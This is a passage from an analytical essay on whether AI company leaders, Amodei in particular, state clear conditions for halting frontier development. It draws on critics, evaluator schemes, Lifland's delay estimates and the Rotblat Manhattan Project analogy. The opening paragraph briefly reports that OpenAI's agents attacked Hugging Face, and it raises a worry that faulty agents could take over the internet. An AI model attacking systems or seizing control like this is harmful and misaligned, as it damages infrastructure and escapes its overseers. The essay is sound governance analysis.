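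Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, but Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

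He proposes three steps. Every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The steps would help outsiders see whether a company was keeping its promises, but they don't specify what result would persuade Anthropic to stop.

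Amodei came closer to naming a stopping condition in November. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a change in the leaders' own beliefs, which outsiders can't observe or judge, and he doesn't say what evidence would cause it. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful people can make the risks very small.

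An older Anthropic statement put the burden of proof the other way round. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company considered the possibility that nobody can make very powerful AI safe. It warned that signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though this might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. It did not promise to stop building in the meantime, but a director in 2023 could have asked whether the company had that evidence yet. The 2026 sentence leads to a much weaker question, whether Amodei has changed his mind.

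Amodei also writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", pointing to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. By the same probability rule, if those sacrifices support the strategy, then the occasions when Anthropic could have made a sacrifice and didn't must count against it. Mowshowitz thinks the record contains both, along with cases in which circumstances left the company little choice. The sacrifices are also better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere than that the world is safer with Anthropic in front, because a sincere company could give up a billion dollars and still have started a race that harms everyone.

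Part of Amodei's argument can be tested. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, its recruits tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then take an interest. Researchers could check how soon rivals adopted particular practices and whether they kept them when this became expensive. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is not worth it if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. They disagree about how large these two effects are, which evidence could in principle settle.

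The evaluators may also be unable to judge Anthropic independently. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors have the government's backing. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement may end up like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but expects the company to revise its proposals when they get in its way.

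That is a prediction, and a few months' evidence is available. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the company had also delayed a large training run by six weeks and agreed to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors. This counts against paddo's verdict, written the day after the essay, that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy:

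| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from a very uncertain model. The measures are real, and evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps to them. But a waiting period ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned about the AI model, so it slows the company down without setting a condition for stopping.

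Amodei's agreement with most of Coxon's warning makes dissent safer, because a researcher at Anthropic can now repeat those parts without contradicting the chief executive. It may also make dissent less useful, because he has already accepted them and drawn a different conclusion. To persuade him, the researcher would have to say which evidence should change his conclusion, and the essays contain very little she could cite.

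### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did stop working on the atomic bomb when his reason for building it disappeared. Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of the bomb, but feared that Germany would build one and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave and was gone by Christmas.

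Unlike most promises by AI companies, his reason for doing the work was set beforehand and depended on a fact that other people could investigate. A special intelligence mission was following the Allied armies to do so. Even this mission was not fully independent, since it reported to General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, but its findings still undermined the project's original justification.

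Almost everyone else stayed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a group of physicists at Los Alamos, later said he could not understand why he hadn't stopped when Germany surrendered. People there had not been considering leaving. Rotblat may have contributed to that, because colleagues who shared his doubts would not have learned of them. The security services suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was going home because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

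The people who stayed were not necessarily relying on a justification that could never be proved wrong. Ending the war with Japan was a new and serious reason to continue. But the project had begun as a way to deter one enemy and took on another purpose soon after the first was gone, and no one ever decided at a meeting whether the new purpose was good enough.

Rotblat's reason could lapse because it depended on a specific rival. The founding argument at AI companies usually concerns anyone who would otherwise build the technology. If OpenAI became more careful, the argument would still apply to Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese laboratories and companies that don't exist yet. Amodei also gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might develop AI first, it will bring great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. A verified agreement with China would remove only the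 first. A leader can honestly have three reasons, but should say whether any one would be enough by itself. Otherwise, a critic could spend years disproving them one at a time.

### What leaders can fairly say in reply

An argument that nobody can refute may still be true. It could well be safest for humanity if a careful company leads, and it's nobody's fault that we can't observe the alternative. People who want the companies to stop can't observe the alternative either. A critic who treats every sacrifice by Anthropic as public relations and every failure to make one as greed also holds a belief that everything confirms, and so breaks the probability rule just as the imaginary chief executive did.

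A policy that never changed would be worse than one that changes often. Amodei argued in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. At the time, he therefore supported rules requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. Once models seriously threatened cybersecurity, he called for compulsory outside testing and government power to block releases. This is how people are supposed to respond to evidence, and the change would restrict his own company. He also now favours slowing down, which he thought made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones.

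Agreement with a critic can also be sincere. A chief executive who believed Coxon was largely right would say so, and would probably look for a way to act on it without destroying the company. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amodei had already said in a November 2025 *60 Minutes* interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, deciding the technology's future. If the government could block models, someone other than the leader would be the judge.

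The strongest reply is that a company that restricts itself while its competitors do not may only hand them the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front. Amodei similarly told Good Morning America that a pause would be effective only if countries and laboratories all agreed.

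Whether a careful company makes the world safer by staying in the race depends on how much competition raises the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the company would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built a very powerful system first, and its reckless rival would have a 10% chance. If the careful company stops, the rival wins and the risk is 10%. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 7%, so stopping would be a mistake. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises their risks to 8% and 14%, the average becomes 11%, slightly worse than the 10% risk if the careful company stopped.

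Whether the founding argument is correct therefore depends on how much the race itself adds to the danger. Leaders who believe the argument must think this amount is small. They could publish their estimate, however rough, and say how large the added danger would have to be before they changed course. Directors could then ask each year whether the estimate still looked right, and researchers who disagreed could produce their own.

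A company has options between an unconditional promise to stop and no promise at all. It could promise to pause if named competitors did the same and outside inspectors confirmed it. It could also keep a firm rule and make the exception harder to use. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this. The company said that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. A board could also bar the chief executive from using the exception until the directors have heard directly from the researchers who ran the tests and then held a recorded vote.
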